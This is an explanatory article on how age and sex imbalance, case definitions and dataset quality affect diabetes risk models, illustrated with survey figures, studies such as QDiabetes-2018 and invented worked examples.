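# Age and Sex Balance in the Training Data of Diabetes Risk Models

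## What a diabetes risk model does and why age matters to it

Diabetes is a chronic disease in which blood glucose stays too high, either because the body makes too little insulin (type 1) or because it cannot use insulin properly (type 2). Type 2 accounts for 90 to 95% of diagnosed cases in adults, according to *A U.S. Report Card*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) updated in February 2026. The CDC counts 40.1 million Americans with diabetes, and more than one in four of the adults among them do not know they have it.

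A diabetes risk model is a formula or computer program that uses a few facts about a person, such as age, sex, weight and family history, to estimate the probability that the person has diabetes or will develop it. Health services use such models to decide whom to send for a blood test. Developers fit the model to the records of people whose outcome they already know (the training cohort) and then apply it to other people (the target population). The two groups may differ considerably in age and sex. For example, a model fitted to hospital clinic patients who are mostly over 60 may be used in a workplace screening programme where most people are under 50. Because the risk of diabetes rises steeply with age, such a mismatch can make the predictions wrong for part of the target population.

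### Detecting diabetes and predicting it

A detection model estimates the chance that a person currently has undiagnosed diabetes. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) covers ten clinical prediction tasks, one of which uses such a model. Its data came from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews, examines and tests a sample of the US population. The dataset held 45,431 participants over 20 with no earlier diagnosis, of whom 4.0% had an HbA1c of 6.5% or more. HbA1c is a blood measure of average glucose over the past few months, and 6.5% is the usual cut-off for diabetes. The predictors included age, sex, waist, blood pressure, smoking and sleep, all of which a clinic can ask about or measure without drawing blood. A blood test can check the model's estimate the same day.

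A prediction model estimates the chance that people without diabetes will develop it over a period of years. *Development and validation of QDiabetes-2018 risk prediction algorithm to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox and Coupland, 2017) presents a model built from general-practice records in England. The model gives a ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes for people aged 25 to 84, which can be checked only by following people over time. In the part of the data used to build the model, 178,314 people received a first diagnosis during 42.72 million person-years of follow-up, or about 4.2 per 1,000 people a year.

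In practice, detection and prediction are often used together. The English guidance that Hippisley-Cox and Coupland describe uses a risk score to pick out people with a ten-year risk of at least 5.6%, then a blood test to show which of them already have diabetes and which are close to it. A developer still has to know which task a model performs. Detection depends on prevalence, the share of a group that has the disease at a given time, and in particular on the undiagnosed cases. Prediction depends on incidence, the rate at which people free of the disease develop it. Prevalence and incidence change differently with age.

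### One rule, two people

An invented detection rule shows how age enters the calculation. It adds up a score:

score = −5.5 + 0.06 × age + 0.08 × (body mass index − 25) + 0.7 if a parent or sibling has diabetes

The score is the logarithm of the odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts the score to a risk.

Suppose two women, one aged 30 and the other 60, each have a body mass index of 30 and a mother with diabetes. The younger woman scores −5.5 + 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.7 = −2.6, a risk of 6.9%. The older woman scores −0.8, a risk of 31%. The thirty-year age difference alone multiplies the odds by about six.

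The weights in a real rule come from the training cohort. The weight of 0.06 implies that each year of age raises the odds by about 6%, whether a person is 25 or 75, and the weight of 0.08 gives a point of body mass index the same effect at every age. Either assumption could hold for older people and fail for younger ones. If most cases in the cohort are over 60, the fitted weights will suit people over 60, because fitting that group well reduces the total error most. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland let the effects of continuous predictors follow curves in their model and added interaction terms, which allow the weight of a risk factor to change with age. Interaction terms help only if the cohort has enough younger cases to estimate them.

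### How common diabetes is, by age and sex

*Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) gives the most recent US survey figures for diagnosed and undiagnosed diabetes by age. It uses NHANES data from August 2021 to August 2023 and counts a person as undiagnosed if a blood test met the criteria for diabetes but the person reported no diagnosis.

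| Group | People in sample | All diabetes | Diagnosed | Undiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20–39 | 688 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Age 40–59 | 861 | 17.7% | 12.1% | 5.6% |
| Age 60 and over | 1,389 | 27.3% | 20.5% | 6.8% |
| Men | 1,306 | 18.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |
| Women | 1,632 | 13.7% | 9.7% | 3.9% |

The total prevalence of diabetes is more than seven times as high in the oldest age group as in the youngest. The prevalence of undiagnosed diabetes, which a detection model is meant to find, rises steeply up to middle age but only slightly after that, from 5.6% at ages 40 to 59 to 6.8% at 60 and over. A developer who relies on total prevalence will therefore overestimate how much the oldest group differs from the middle one in undiagnosed diabetes.

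The incidence of diabetes appears to peak in middle age, while its prevalence keeps rising. CDC's *National Diabetes Statistics Report*, in an edition with data for 2021, gives 3.0 new diagnoses per 1,000 adults a year at ages 18 to 44, 10.1 at ages 45 to 64, and 6.8 from age 65. The confidence intervals of the two older groups overlap slightly, so the drop after 65 is less certain than the rise before it. Prevalence in the same age groups, from NHANES data for 2017 to 2020, was 4.8%, 18.9% and 29.2%. It can rise while incidence falls because people rarely lose a diagnosis of diabetes, so cases accumulate with age. The American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes* gives a similar prevalence for the oldest group in 2023, 28.8%.

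Men have more diabetes than women in most of these data. The CDC incidence figures are 6.4 per 1,000 for men and 5.5 for women, though the intervals overlap widely. It is unclear which sex has more undiagnosed diabetes. Gwira and colleagues found 5.1% in men and 3.9% in women, which was not a statistically significant difference, while the earlier NHANES data in the CDC report show 3.9% in women and 2.8% in men. The gap can be much larger in other countries. Kim (2026), in *Trends in the Prevalence of Diabetes, 2015–2024*, reports an age-standardized prevalence of 13.3% in Korean men and 7.8% in Korean women in 2024. Prevalence peaked among men in their sixties (35.5%) and among women aged 70 and over (28.5%). A model fitted in one country may reproduce that country's sex gap when used in another.

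Type 2 diabetes used to be rare in young people but is becoming more common. The SEARCH for Diabetes in Youth study followed diagnoses among Americans under 20 from 2002 to 2018. According to U.S. Pharmacist's summary of the results, the incidence of type 2 rose by 5.31% a year, so it slightly more than doubled over the period. By the end, type 2 had overtaken type 1 at ages 15 to 19, with 19.7 new cases per 100,000 compared with 14.6. Worldwide, *Global, regional, and national trends and burden of diabetes mellitus type 2*, an analysis of Global Burden of Disease data, reports that incidence among people aged 15 to 24 rose from 56.0 new cases per 100,000 in 1990 to 123.9 in 2021.

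HealthDay (2026) reported a larger rise in Colorado, where Tessa Crume of the Colorado School of Public Health and colleagues found that the rate of new type 2 cases in the state's diabetes registry rose tenfold, from 2.37 per 100,000 people aged 10 to 19 in 2002 to 22.30 in 2023. But the yearly growth rates in the same report, 2.92% up to 2013 and 4.72% from 2014, compound to only about a doubling. The starting figure may be unusually low, or the endpoints and the trend may have been calculated differently. Until Crume's group publishes the full study, a doubling is the safer estimate, and it agrees with SEARCH.

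Even after this growth, young cases remain rare. The SEARCH rate at ages 15 to 19 is about 0.2 per 1,000 a year, roughly a fiftieth of the rate of diagnosed diabetes at ages 45 to 64. But young cases matter more than their number suggests. Among US adults with diagnosed diabetes, CDC found an HbA1c of 10% or higher, a sign of very poor control, in 10.4% of those aged 18 to 44 and 2.6% of those aged 65 and over.

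### How to measure a model

An invented cohort of 10,000 people illustrates the standard measures. It has 2,000 people aged 20 to 39, of whom 40 (2%) have diabetes, 4,000 aged 40 to 59, of whom 400 (10%) have it, and 4,000 aged 60 and over, of whom 800 (20%) have it. In total, 1,240 people (12.4%) have diabetes. Suppose a very crude model uses only a person's age group to predict a risk of 2%, 10% or 20%.

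Discrimination is a model's ability to rank cases above non-cases. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random case than to a random non-case, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The crude model has an AUC of 0.67 in the whole cohort because cases tend to be older. Within any single age group its AUC is 0.5, since everyone in the group gets the same risk. Part of the AUC of any diabetes model that covers a wide age range comes from ranking older people above younger ones.

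Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A model can be calibrated overall without being calibrated within each group. The crude model is perfectly calibrated in each group. Among the 2,000 younger adults, for example, it predicts 40 cases, and there are 40. An even cruder model that assigns everyone a 12.4% risk is calibrated overall, with 1,240 cases predicted and 1,240 observed, but it predicts 248 cases among the younger adults instead of 40.

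Two numbers summarize miscalibration. The calibration intercept, ideally 0, shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. Andersen and colleagues explain that a negative value means overestimation and a positive value means underestimation. At an intercept of −0.7, for example, the true odds are about half the predicted odds. The calibration slope, ideally 1, shows whether predicted risks are too extreme (below 1) or not extreme enough (above 1). With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, people with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of about 19%, and people with a predicted risk of 95% have an actual risk of about 81%.

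A decision threshold is the predicted risk above which a person is offered a test or treatment. In the example of the two women, a threshold of 10% means the 60-year-old (31%) is offered a blood test and the 30-year-old (6.9%) is not, although her risk is more than three times the average for younger adults in the invented cohort. The choice of threshold also implies how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found. Decision curve analysis, which Hippisley-Cox and Coupland used to judge QDiabetes, weights each false alarm by the odds at the threshold. At 5.6% those odds are about 1 to 17, so the threshold makes sense if finding one future case is worth about 17 needless follow-ups. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland think the health service chose 5.6% mainly to avoid missing cases.

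Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags at the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the crude age-group model flags everyone over 40 and catches 1,200 of 1,240 cases, a sensitivity of 97%. It catches none of the 40 cases among younger adults. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would mean testing all 10,000 people.

### Three kinds of imbalance

Discussions of "imbalanced data" often run together three conditions that have different remedies.

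Outcome imbalance means that a dataset has far fewer cases than non-cases. The invented cohort has 1,240 cases and 8,760 non-cases. The NHANES detection data that Andersen and colleagues used are more imbalanced, with 4 cases for every 96 non-cases. In machine-learning papers, "class imbalance" usually means outcome imbalance.

Group imbalance means that a dataset has far fewer people of one age or sex than of another. The invented cohort has half as many younger adults as people in either of the other age groups. A dataset can have severe group imbalance but little outcome imbalance. For example, another dataset that Andersen and colleagues used, a long-standing benchmark, includes only women. All 768 are of Pima Indian heritage, and 35% have diabetes.

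The remaining condition is a shortage of cases within the group itself, which is usually the main problem for younger adults. The 2,000 younger adults in the invented cohort include only 40 cases from which a model can learn what diabetes looks like before age 40. The same problem occurs in real surveys. Gwira and colleagues had 688 people aged 20 to 39, and their estimated prevalence of 1.3% implies that about nine had undiagnosed diabetes. That count is rough because the published percentages are weighted to match the US population. The confidence interval for the prevalence runs from 0.5% to 3.0%. Older groups can also have too few cases. In *Association between the triglyceride-glucose index and risk of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a comparison of Chinese and Japanese cohorts, the group of Japanese women aged 70 and over had 17 members and no new cases, although incidence otherwise peaked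 in that age band.

Correcting one of these conditions can leave the others in place. If the invented cohort had 3,333 people in each of its three age groups, the groups would be balanced, but the younger adults would still include only about 67 cases. It would take 20,000 younger adults to reach 400 cases, as many as the middle group has. Randomly duplicating cases until they equal the non-cases would remove the outcome imbalance, but the 40 younger cases would become about 280 records of the same 40 people. A large enough dataset can avoid a shortage of cases without any balancing. If younger adults made up just 2% of the 178,314 cases behind QDiabetes, that would still be more than 3,500 people.

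Whether adding younger patients removes age bias depends largely on how many diabetes cases they add, though people often argue that including them is enough. Prevalence describes the disease and does not by itself justify a dataset's age mix, though people also often argue that an older dataset is fair because older people have more diabetes.

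## Defining the population and what counts as a case

A developer first decides whom the model will serve, including their ages, the setting, and the kind of diabetes they are at risk of. Without this target population to compare a training cohort with, the developer cannot judge whether the cohort has too few younger people. The developer then chooses the label, which is the recorded fact that makes someone count as a case, such as a blood test result or a diagnosis in a medical record. The same label can mean different things for a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

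### Where screening starts

Screening guidance largely determines who reaches a model in practice. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommends screening adults aged 35 to 70 for type 2 diabetes and prediabetes (blood glucose above normal but below the diabetic range) if they have overweight or obesity, have no symptoms and are not pregnant. In 2021 the panel lowered the starting age to 35 from the 40 it had set in 2015, because data suggested that incidence rises at 35 and because of evidence that treating newly diagnosed diabetes brings benefits. Some people who commented on the draft wanted screening for all adults, but the panel replied that the evidence best supports starting at 35. It advises clinicians to consider earlier screening for people from ethnic groups with high rates of diabetes, and for people with a family history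 of diabetes or a history of gestational diabetes, which appears during pregnancy.

The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), part of its care standards for 2026, recommends testing everyone from age 35, whatever their weight. Younger adults qualify if they have overweight or obesity and at least one risk factor, such as a parent or sibling with diabetes, high blood pressure or physical inactivity. Children qualify on similar terms from puberty or age 10, whichever comes first. In 2021 the Task Force listed the association's age for universal testing as 45, so a cohort that started at that age would leave out people aged 35 to 44, whom the current guidance covers.

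In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) encourages all eligible adults aged 40 and over to have a risk assessment in its guideline *Type 2 diabetes* (2012, last updated in 2017). It extends this to ages 25 to 39 for people of South Asian, Chinese, African-Caribbean, black African and other high-risk ethnic backgrounds because, according to *Type 2 diabetes risk identification and prevention*, a guide to using the recommendations, type 2 is more common in these groups and tends to start earlier. The NHS Health Check, a national programme, covers ages 40 to 74, but NICE tells GPs not to exclude anyone from assessment because of age, including people aged 75 and over.

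A risk model has more influence in England, where a high score is the usual route to a blood test, than under the American guidance, where age and weight alone can be enough to qualify. A 38-year-old in England may therefore miss the test if the model underestimates their risk.

Whichever guidance applies, the younger adults a model is used on differ from younger adults in general. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 younger adults in the invented cohort have overweight and a further risk factor, and that this subgroup includes 30 of the 40 cases. Prevalence is then 6% in the subgroup and 2% in the whole age group. A model that gives every younger adult a 2% risk is calibrated for the age group, but it predicts only a third of the risk among those a clinic would test under the American Diabetes Association's criteria. A developer building a model for such a clinic needs enough younger people who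 meet those criteria in the training data.

Ethnicity can matter in the same way. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues fitted risk models to NHANES data. A model without ethnicity estimated the risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 at about 1.15%, below the 1.5% at which they consider screening worthwhile. Among Asian patients with that score, the actual rate of diabetes was close to 2%.

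The population for a prediction model must exclude people who already have the disease. To build QDiabetes, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland started with data on 8.64 million people. They removed about 377,000 with an existing diagnosis and another 50,000 whose recorded blood tests were in the diabetic range. They could not identify undiagnosed diabetes in people who had not been tested, and only 16% of patients had complete data on blood glucose, smoking and body mass index. Some people with undiagnosed diabetes therefore probably stayed in and were counted as new cases when a doctor later diagnosed them.

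### Type 1 and type 2 at different ages

Most risk models are meant for type 2 diabetes. They rely on risk factors such as weight and inactivity, and the lifestyle programmes that follow a high score aim to prevent type 2. Type 1, which results from an immune attack on the cells that make insulin, is a small minority of all diabetes but a much larger share among the young. It made up about 43% of new type 1 and type 2 diagnoses at ages 15 to 19 in the SEARCH figures.

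Suppose that 0.6% of people in every age group of the invented cohort have type 1 diabetes. Type 1 then accounts for 12 of the 40 younger cases (30%), 24 of the 400 cases aged 40 to 59 (6%) and 24 of the 800 cases aged 60 and over (3%). Its share falls tenfold with age because type 2 becomes much more common.

A label that combines type 1 and type 2 diabetes distorts what a model learns about weight. Suppose that 75% of people with type 2 have obesity, as do 25% of everyone else, including people with type 1. If only type 2 cases count, obesity multiplies the odds of diabetes by 9. If both types count, 24 of the cases under age 40 have obesity and 16 do not, so the multiplier for that group drops to 4.5. Among people aged 60 and over, it drops only to 8.3. A developer might conclude from these figures that weight matters less before 40, but the difference comes entirely from the label.

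The American Diabetes Association lists a body mass index below 25 among the features that suggest type 1 diabetes, along with onset before 35, unintended weight loss and ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). But it also warns doctors not to rule out type 1 because a patient is obese, since obesity is now so common.

Even doctors have difficulty telling type 1 from type 2 diabetes. The association reports that up to 40% of adults with new type 1 can be misdiagnosed, often as type 2. Antibody tests help, but 5 to 10% of people with type 1 have no antibodies. A test of the body's own insulin production (C-peptide) gives a clearer answer about three years after diagnosis. Large screening datasets rarely contain antibody or C-peptide results.

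Whether mixing type 1 and type 2 cases matters depends on the model's purpose. A clinic that wants to find anyone with high blood glucose can reasonably count both, since the same blood test detects them. If a model predicts ten-year risk to refer people to a weight-loss programme, type 1 cases are label errors, and these errors mostly affect predictions for younger adults.

### The insulin rule in QDiabetes-2018

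Hippisley-Cox and Coupland separated type 1 from type 2 diabetes with a rule that earlier studies had also used. They counted anyone diagnosed with diabetes as having type 2 unless a doctor had prescribed them insulin before age 35. The rule suits typical patients, because someone who develops type 1 at 20 usually needs insulin soon, while most people with type 2 develop it later and start on other treatment. The invented patients below are less typical.

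| Patient | Actual type | Type under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who develops type 1 at 42 and starts insulin at once | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| Man who develops type 1 at 32, receives tablets for supposed type 2, and starts insulin at 36 | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| Man of 29 with an inherited single-gene form of diabetes who takes tablets | Neither | Type 2 |
| Woman who develops type 2 at 28 with very high glucose and needs insulin for some months | Type 2 | Not type 2 |
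| Woman who took insulin for gestational diabetes at 30 and develops type 2 at 50 | Type 2 | Not type 2, if the rule covers insulin in pregnancy |

From 35 onwards, the rule counts everyone with newly developed type 1 as a type 2 case. These people are a small share of cases because type 2 is common at those ages. Before 35, the rule mainly removes real type 2 cases that are severe enough to need insulin early. The American Diabetes Association describes a form of type 2 that can begin with ketoacidosis, particularly in some ethnic groups, including Black and Hispanic adults. These patients need insulin at first but can usually stop later. The rule permanently excludes those under 35.

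The rule therefore removes cases from the age groups that have the fewest, and QDiabetes may slightly underestimate risk for people in their late twenties and early thirties. The size of the error is unknown. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland also checked the model by age group, but the check used the same rule, so it could not reveal a fault in it. A developer with similar records can estimate the effect by refitting the model with age cut-offs of 30 and 40, or by treating early insulin as a sign of type 1 only if the prescriptions continue for more than a year. If the predicted risks for younger adults barely change, the choice of rule matters little.

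### Blood tests, diagnoses and self-reports

A blood test is the most direct label, but who counts as a case depends on the test. The American Diabetes Association accepts an HbA1c of 6.5% or more, a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more, or a glucose of 200 mg/dL or more two hours after a sugary drink. These tests identify overlapping but different groups of people. *Triglycerides, Glucose Metabolism, and Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, reports that they detect about 30%, 46% and 90% of cases respectively. A model trained on labels from HbA1c alone may treat as healthy many people whom the two-hour test would identify as diabetic.

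In people without clear symptoms, doctors also need a second abnormal result to confirm the diagnosis, but most surveys test people only once. Relying on one test distorts the case count more among younger adults. If 0.5% of people without diabetes had one misleadingly high result, the invented cohort would gain about 10 false cases on top of the 40 real ones among younger adults, and 16 on top of the 800 among people aged 60 and over. A fifth of the younger group's cases would then be false, compared with 2% of the oldest group's. *The Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) Combined with Explainable Machine Learning*, a study of a model for primary care, took its labels from a single visit and therefore called the outcome "screen-detected" rather than confirmed diabetes.

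Defining cases by HbA1c alone can also misclassify people whose diabetes is being treated. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, Mujahid and Penkova (2026) used this definition to sort 15,356 NHANES adults into 1,828 with diabetes (6.5% or more), 4,279 with prediabetes and 9,249 with normal results. A woman with long-standing diabetes whose treatment has brought her HbA1c down to 6.2% would count as having prediabetes. This error probably affects older people most, because more of them have a diagnosis and take treatment. Mujahid and Penkova acknowledge that HbA1c thresholds alone do not fully match clinical diagnosis, which often draws on several tests and the patient's history.

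A diagnosis stays in a medical record even when treatment lowers the patient's glucose, but it exists only if someone tested the patient. A self-report, usually the answer to a question about whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes, has the same weakness and also depends on the person understanding and remembering what the doctor said. Neither can serve as the label for a model meant to find undiagnosed diabetes, because everyone with undiagnosed diabetes would count as healthy.

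### How uneven testing hides cases

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested how using doctors' diagnoses as labels affects a diabetes risk model. They used data on 18,000 NHANES participants aged 18 to 70 from 2011 to 2018. NHANES includes both a blood test and a question about past diagnosis, so they could train a model to predict diagnosis from age, body mass index and ethnicity, then compare its predicted risks with a fuller label that counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model underestimated risk for every ethnic group, by the largest amount for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

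The likely explanation is that people who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to get a diagnosis. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients visit primary care less often than white patients with similar health. A model trained on diagnoses learns the chance that a person both has diabetes and has been diagnosed with it. It can be perfectly calibrated against diagnoses and still underestimate the chance of having the disease, so testing it on more data with the same label will not detect the problem.

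Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did not compare age groups, but the same mechanism should apply to age wherever younger people with diabetes are less likely to be diagnosed, and worldwide they are much less likely. *Global, regional, and national cascades of diabetes care, 2000–2023* (Stafford, Gage and colleagues, 2025) combined population surveys from 119 countries and territories and modelled the rest. It estimated that in 2023 only 26.2% of people aged 15 to 39 with diabetes had been diagnosed, compared with 69.3% of those aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 71.6 million people were undiagnosed. Men were also less likely than women to have been diagnosed (51.8% against 59.8%), so labels based on diagnoses can misstate the gap between the sexes too.

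The US pattern is in the same direction but much weaker. Based on figures from Gwira and colleagues, about 64% of people aged 20 to 39 with diabetes had a diagnosis, compared with 68% of those aged 40 to 59 and 75% of those aged 60 and over. The sample has too few undiagnosed younger adults for the US data alone to establish a trend. In both sources, part of the gap between age groups may come from false positives on single tests, which inflate the undiagnosed count most where real cases are rare.

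In the invented cohort, a label from diagnoses would record about 26 of the 40 younger cases and 600 of the 800 cases aged 60 and over at the US rates. The oldest group's risk would appear nearly 12 times the youngest group's, instead of 10 times. At the worldwide rates, the label would record about 10 younger cases and 554 older ones, and the oldest group's risk would appear more than 25 times as high. Uneven diagnosis by age is therefore a modest problem for a model built on US data and a serious one in many other countries. Stafford and colleagues estimate that 82.9% of people with diabetes in high-income North America have a diagnosis, compared with 16.3% in central sub-Saharan Africa.

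Screening guidance probably adds to the bias. If doctors routinely test people from 40, records will show a jump in diagnoses at about that age even if the disease itself increases smoothly with age. Type 2 can also go unnoticed for years, so some people diagnosed at 42 developed it in their thirties. A developer who has only medical records can compare the prevalence in each age band with that in a local survey that includes blood tests. Where a survey records both blood tests and diagnoses, it is better to count anyone with a positive test or a diagnosis, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do.

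### What the common datasets contain

Published models rely heavily on a few datasets, which differ in all the respects above. For comparison, the table also includes the general-practice records used to develop QDiabetes.

| Dataset | Ages | Sex | Source of the data | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 21 and over, 54% under 30 | Women only | Measurements of 768 women of Pima heritage | Diabetes, yes or no |
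| NHANES | Children and adults; most models use 18 or 20 and over | Both | US survey with interviews, examinations and blood tests | Blood test, reported diagnosis, or both |
| BRFSS | 18 and over | Both | US telephone survey | Reported diagnosis |
| Kaggle, *Diabetes Prediction Dataset* | 0 to 80 | Both | Unclear, 100,000 records | Diabetes, yes or no |
| Kaggle, *Diabetes Simple Diagnosis* | 0 to 80 | Both | Unclear, 88,380 records | Diabetes, yes or no |
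| QDiabetes records | 25 to 84 | Both | General practices in England | Recorded diagnosis with the insulin rule |

The Pima data come from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases. In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) count 417 women under 30, 270 aged 30 to 50 and 81 over 50, with 268 cases of diabetes overall. The dataset has few older women, and diabetes is far more common in it than among young US adults in general. A model trained on it is of little use for estimating how risk changes with age elsewhere. The data also contain zeros for glucose, blood pressure, body mass index, insulin and skin thickness, which are impossible or implausible in a living person. Many researchers treat these zeros as missing values, but Yata and colleagues kept them as recorded, so two studies of the Pima data may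 have used different inputs.

NHANES is the most useful public source for a detection model, because it tests people regardless of whether they see a doctor. However, it examines each participant only once, so it cannot show who will develop diabetes later. Only a subsample who attend in the morning have their fasting glucose measured. Mujahid and Penkova filled the gaps with the median value, and fasting glucose was still the strongest predictor of prediabetes in their model. Their merged file held 19,307 people, of whom 15,356 remained after they dropped children and people with missing values. A developer should count the younger cases after this step, since missing values may be more common at some ages than at others.

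The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) surveys adults in all 50 states by telephone. *Racial and ethnic disparities in diabetes-related healthcare service use*, a study of its 2016 to 2021 rounds, notes that participants must answer for themselves and that the survey covers only people living outside institutions. It therefore misses nursing home residents and people too ill or confused to take a call, most of whom are likely to be old. At younger ages, the main weakness is the reliance on reported diagnoses, which leaves out everyone with undiagnosed diabetes. The researchers excluded prediabetes and gestational diabetes from the cases. Other users of BRFSS need to make the same choice explicitly, because counting gestational diabetes would add cases only among women, and mostly younger ones.

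The Kaggle files need the most caution. Kaggle is a website where anyone can upload a dataset, and Shi and Sun (2024), in *Integrated bagging-RF learning model for diabetes diagnosis in middle-aged and elderly population*, gave it as the only source for the two popular files they used. The first has 8,500 cases among 100,000 records, and the second has 8,424 among 88,380. Their columns and age ranges are nearly the same, so the files may share records. If they do, testing a model trained on one file against the other would not be an independent check.

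The glucose values in the second file are also hard to believe. They are supposedly fasting levels, but their mean is 137 mg/dL, above the cut-off for diabetes, although fewer than one record in ten is a case. Even if every case had the file's highest value, 300 mg/dL, the people without diabetes would average about 120 mg/dL, which is in the prediabetes range. Either the values are not fasting glucose or the records do not come from an ordinary population.

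Both files cover ages 0 to 80 and don't record the type of diabetes. The first has about 1,710 cases aged 50 or below, some of whom may be children with type 1. Both files include HbA1c and blood glucose as inputs. If the diabetes label came from the same measurements, a model with those inputs would mostly be reconstructing the diagnosis. Mujahid and Penkova left HbA1c out of their inputs for this reason.

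Data cleaning can also change the definition of a case. Shi and Sun removed outliers, including every record in the first file with an HbA1c above 7.92% or a glucose above 227.5 mg/dL. Almost everyone with levels that high has diabetes, so this removed the most obvious cases. Shi and Sun studied only people aged 50 to 80. The loss could be larger among younger adults, because CDC figures show that very high HbA1c is more common in younger adults with diabetes than in older ones.

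Before using either file, a developer should find out who collected the records, in which country and years, and how they decided who had diabetes. Without those answers, the files can be used to practise methods but not to estimate anyone's risk at a given age.

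## What prevalence can and cannot say about a dataset's age mix

Diabetes is rarer in younger people, so developers often defend a dataset with few younger cases as reflecting the disease as it is. This is right about average risks, but the same argument is often used to make claims about how well a model works for younger adults, which cannot be determined from prevalence.

### The case for mirroring the population

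The best support for the argument is that logistic regression, the method behind most risk scores, produces predicted risks that add up to the number of cases in the training cohort. If the cohort matches the target population, the average predicted risk will be right for that population too.

Changing the age mix of a dataset can distort a model's risk estimates. Suppose a developer decides that 40 younger cases in the invented cohort of 10,000 are too few and adds 360 younger patients from a diabetes clinic. The younger group now has 400 cases among 2,360 people, or 17%, and the model will estimate younger adults' risk at about eight times its true level.

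Older people also provide more information per record. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that weights each person in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the person's risk. Someone with a 20% risk has a weight of 0.16, about eight times the 0.02 for someone with a 2% risk. If a risk factor such as weight has the same effect at every age, recruiting mostly older people is the way to estimate that effect with the fewest records.

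Shi and Sun fitted their model only to people aged 50 to 80, citing the high prevalence of diabetes at those ages. They complained that current research "neglects the particular diabetes prediction of high-risk groups". Prevalence is a reasonable basis for choosing a target population, but it doesn't justify using the model on a 35-year-old. A clinic that sees only people over 50 doesn't need records from younger people.

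*Machine learning and deep learning predictive models for type 2 diabetes* (Fregoso-Aparicio, Noguez and colleagues, 2021) reviews 90 studies and lists outcome imbalance and the age of participants among the risks of bias. It notes that because diabetes usually begins later in life, many datasets cover only ages 40 to 80 or so, while others start at 21.

### The cohort of 10,000 as a count of cases

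Younger adults make up 20% of the people in the invented cohort and 3% of the cases (40 of 1,240). If the developer recruits another 2,000 younger adults in the same way, the group will have about 80 cases among 4,000 people, and its prevalence will still be about 2%.

The prevalence of the whole cohort falls from 12.4% to 10.7% because the cohort now has a larger share of low-risk people. But nobody's risk has changed, and a model that includes age group will still predict 2%, 10% and 20% for the three groups. The warning about distorted averages therefore applies when a developer picks extra people because they have diabetes, as in the clinic example, but not when the developer picks them by age, as long as the model includes age.

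The additional 40 cases are the useful part of the new data, but we cannot tell from prevalence whether 40 or 80 cases are enough. A prevalence of 2% could mean 4 cases among 200 people or 2,000 cases among 100,000. Both samples match the population equally well, but only the larger one could be used to estimate how weight, blood pressure and family history combine to affect risk before age 40.

### How recruitment sets a dataset's prevalence

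The argument also assumes that the dataset mirrors the population. In many datasets, the share of cases depends mainly on whom the researchers recruited. Among the studies that Fregoso-Aparicio and colleagues tabulate, Choi and colleagues had 8,454 people aged 40 to 72, of whom 4.8% had diabetes, while Boutilier and colleagues had 2,278 people aged 35 to 63, of whom 37% did. Age cannot explain the gap, because the group with more diabetes was, if anything, younger. Differences in country, case definition and recruitment could all have contributed.

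Researchers sometimes set the share of people with diabetes themselves. Li and colleagues, in the same table, had 570 people with diabetes, 570 with prediabetes and 570 with neither. In another entry, Vangeepuram and colleagues had 2,858 people aged 12 to 19, of whom 828 (29%) appear as diabetes cases. The SEARCH study found only about 35 new cases per 100,000 people a year at ages 15 to 19, counting type 1 and type 2 together, so the 29% probably includes prediabetes and is far too high to be the prevalence of diabetes among teenagers.

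Selective testing has a similar effect in ordinary medical records. If the clinic in the earlier example tests only the 500 younger adults who meet the American Diabetes Association's criteria, its recorded prevalence among younger adults will be 6%. A model trained on these records with age group as its only input would give the 1,500 untested younger adults a risk of 6%, although only 10 of them (0.7%) have diabetes. Labels based on past diagnoses, which miss a larger share of cases in younger adults, can instead make that prevalence too low.

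In one of the Kaggle files that Shi and Sun used, people over 50 make up 41% of the records (35,892 of 88,380) and 79% of the diabetes cases (6,696 of 8,424). Prevalence is therefore 19% above 50 and 3% at 50 and below. Diabetes is more common in the older group, as expected, but this plausible pattern proves little. The 1,728 cases aged 50 or below would be plenty for fitting a model if they were real and distinct people.

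There is good reason to doubt that the data are authentic. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined a Kaggle stroke dataset and a widely used Kaggle diabetes dataset, which may be one of the two that Shi and Sun used. They found no information on when, where, why or how either was collected, and they could not verify that the data were authentic. Yet they found 125 studies that had built prediction models on the two datasets. According to QUT (2026), Gibson's university in Australia, journals have retracted seven articles that used them.

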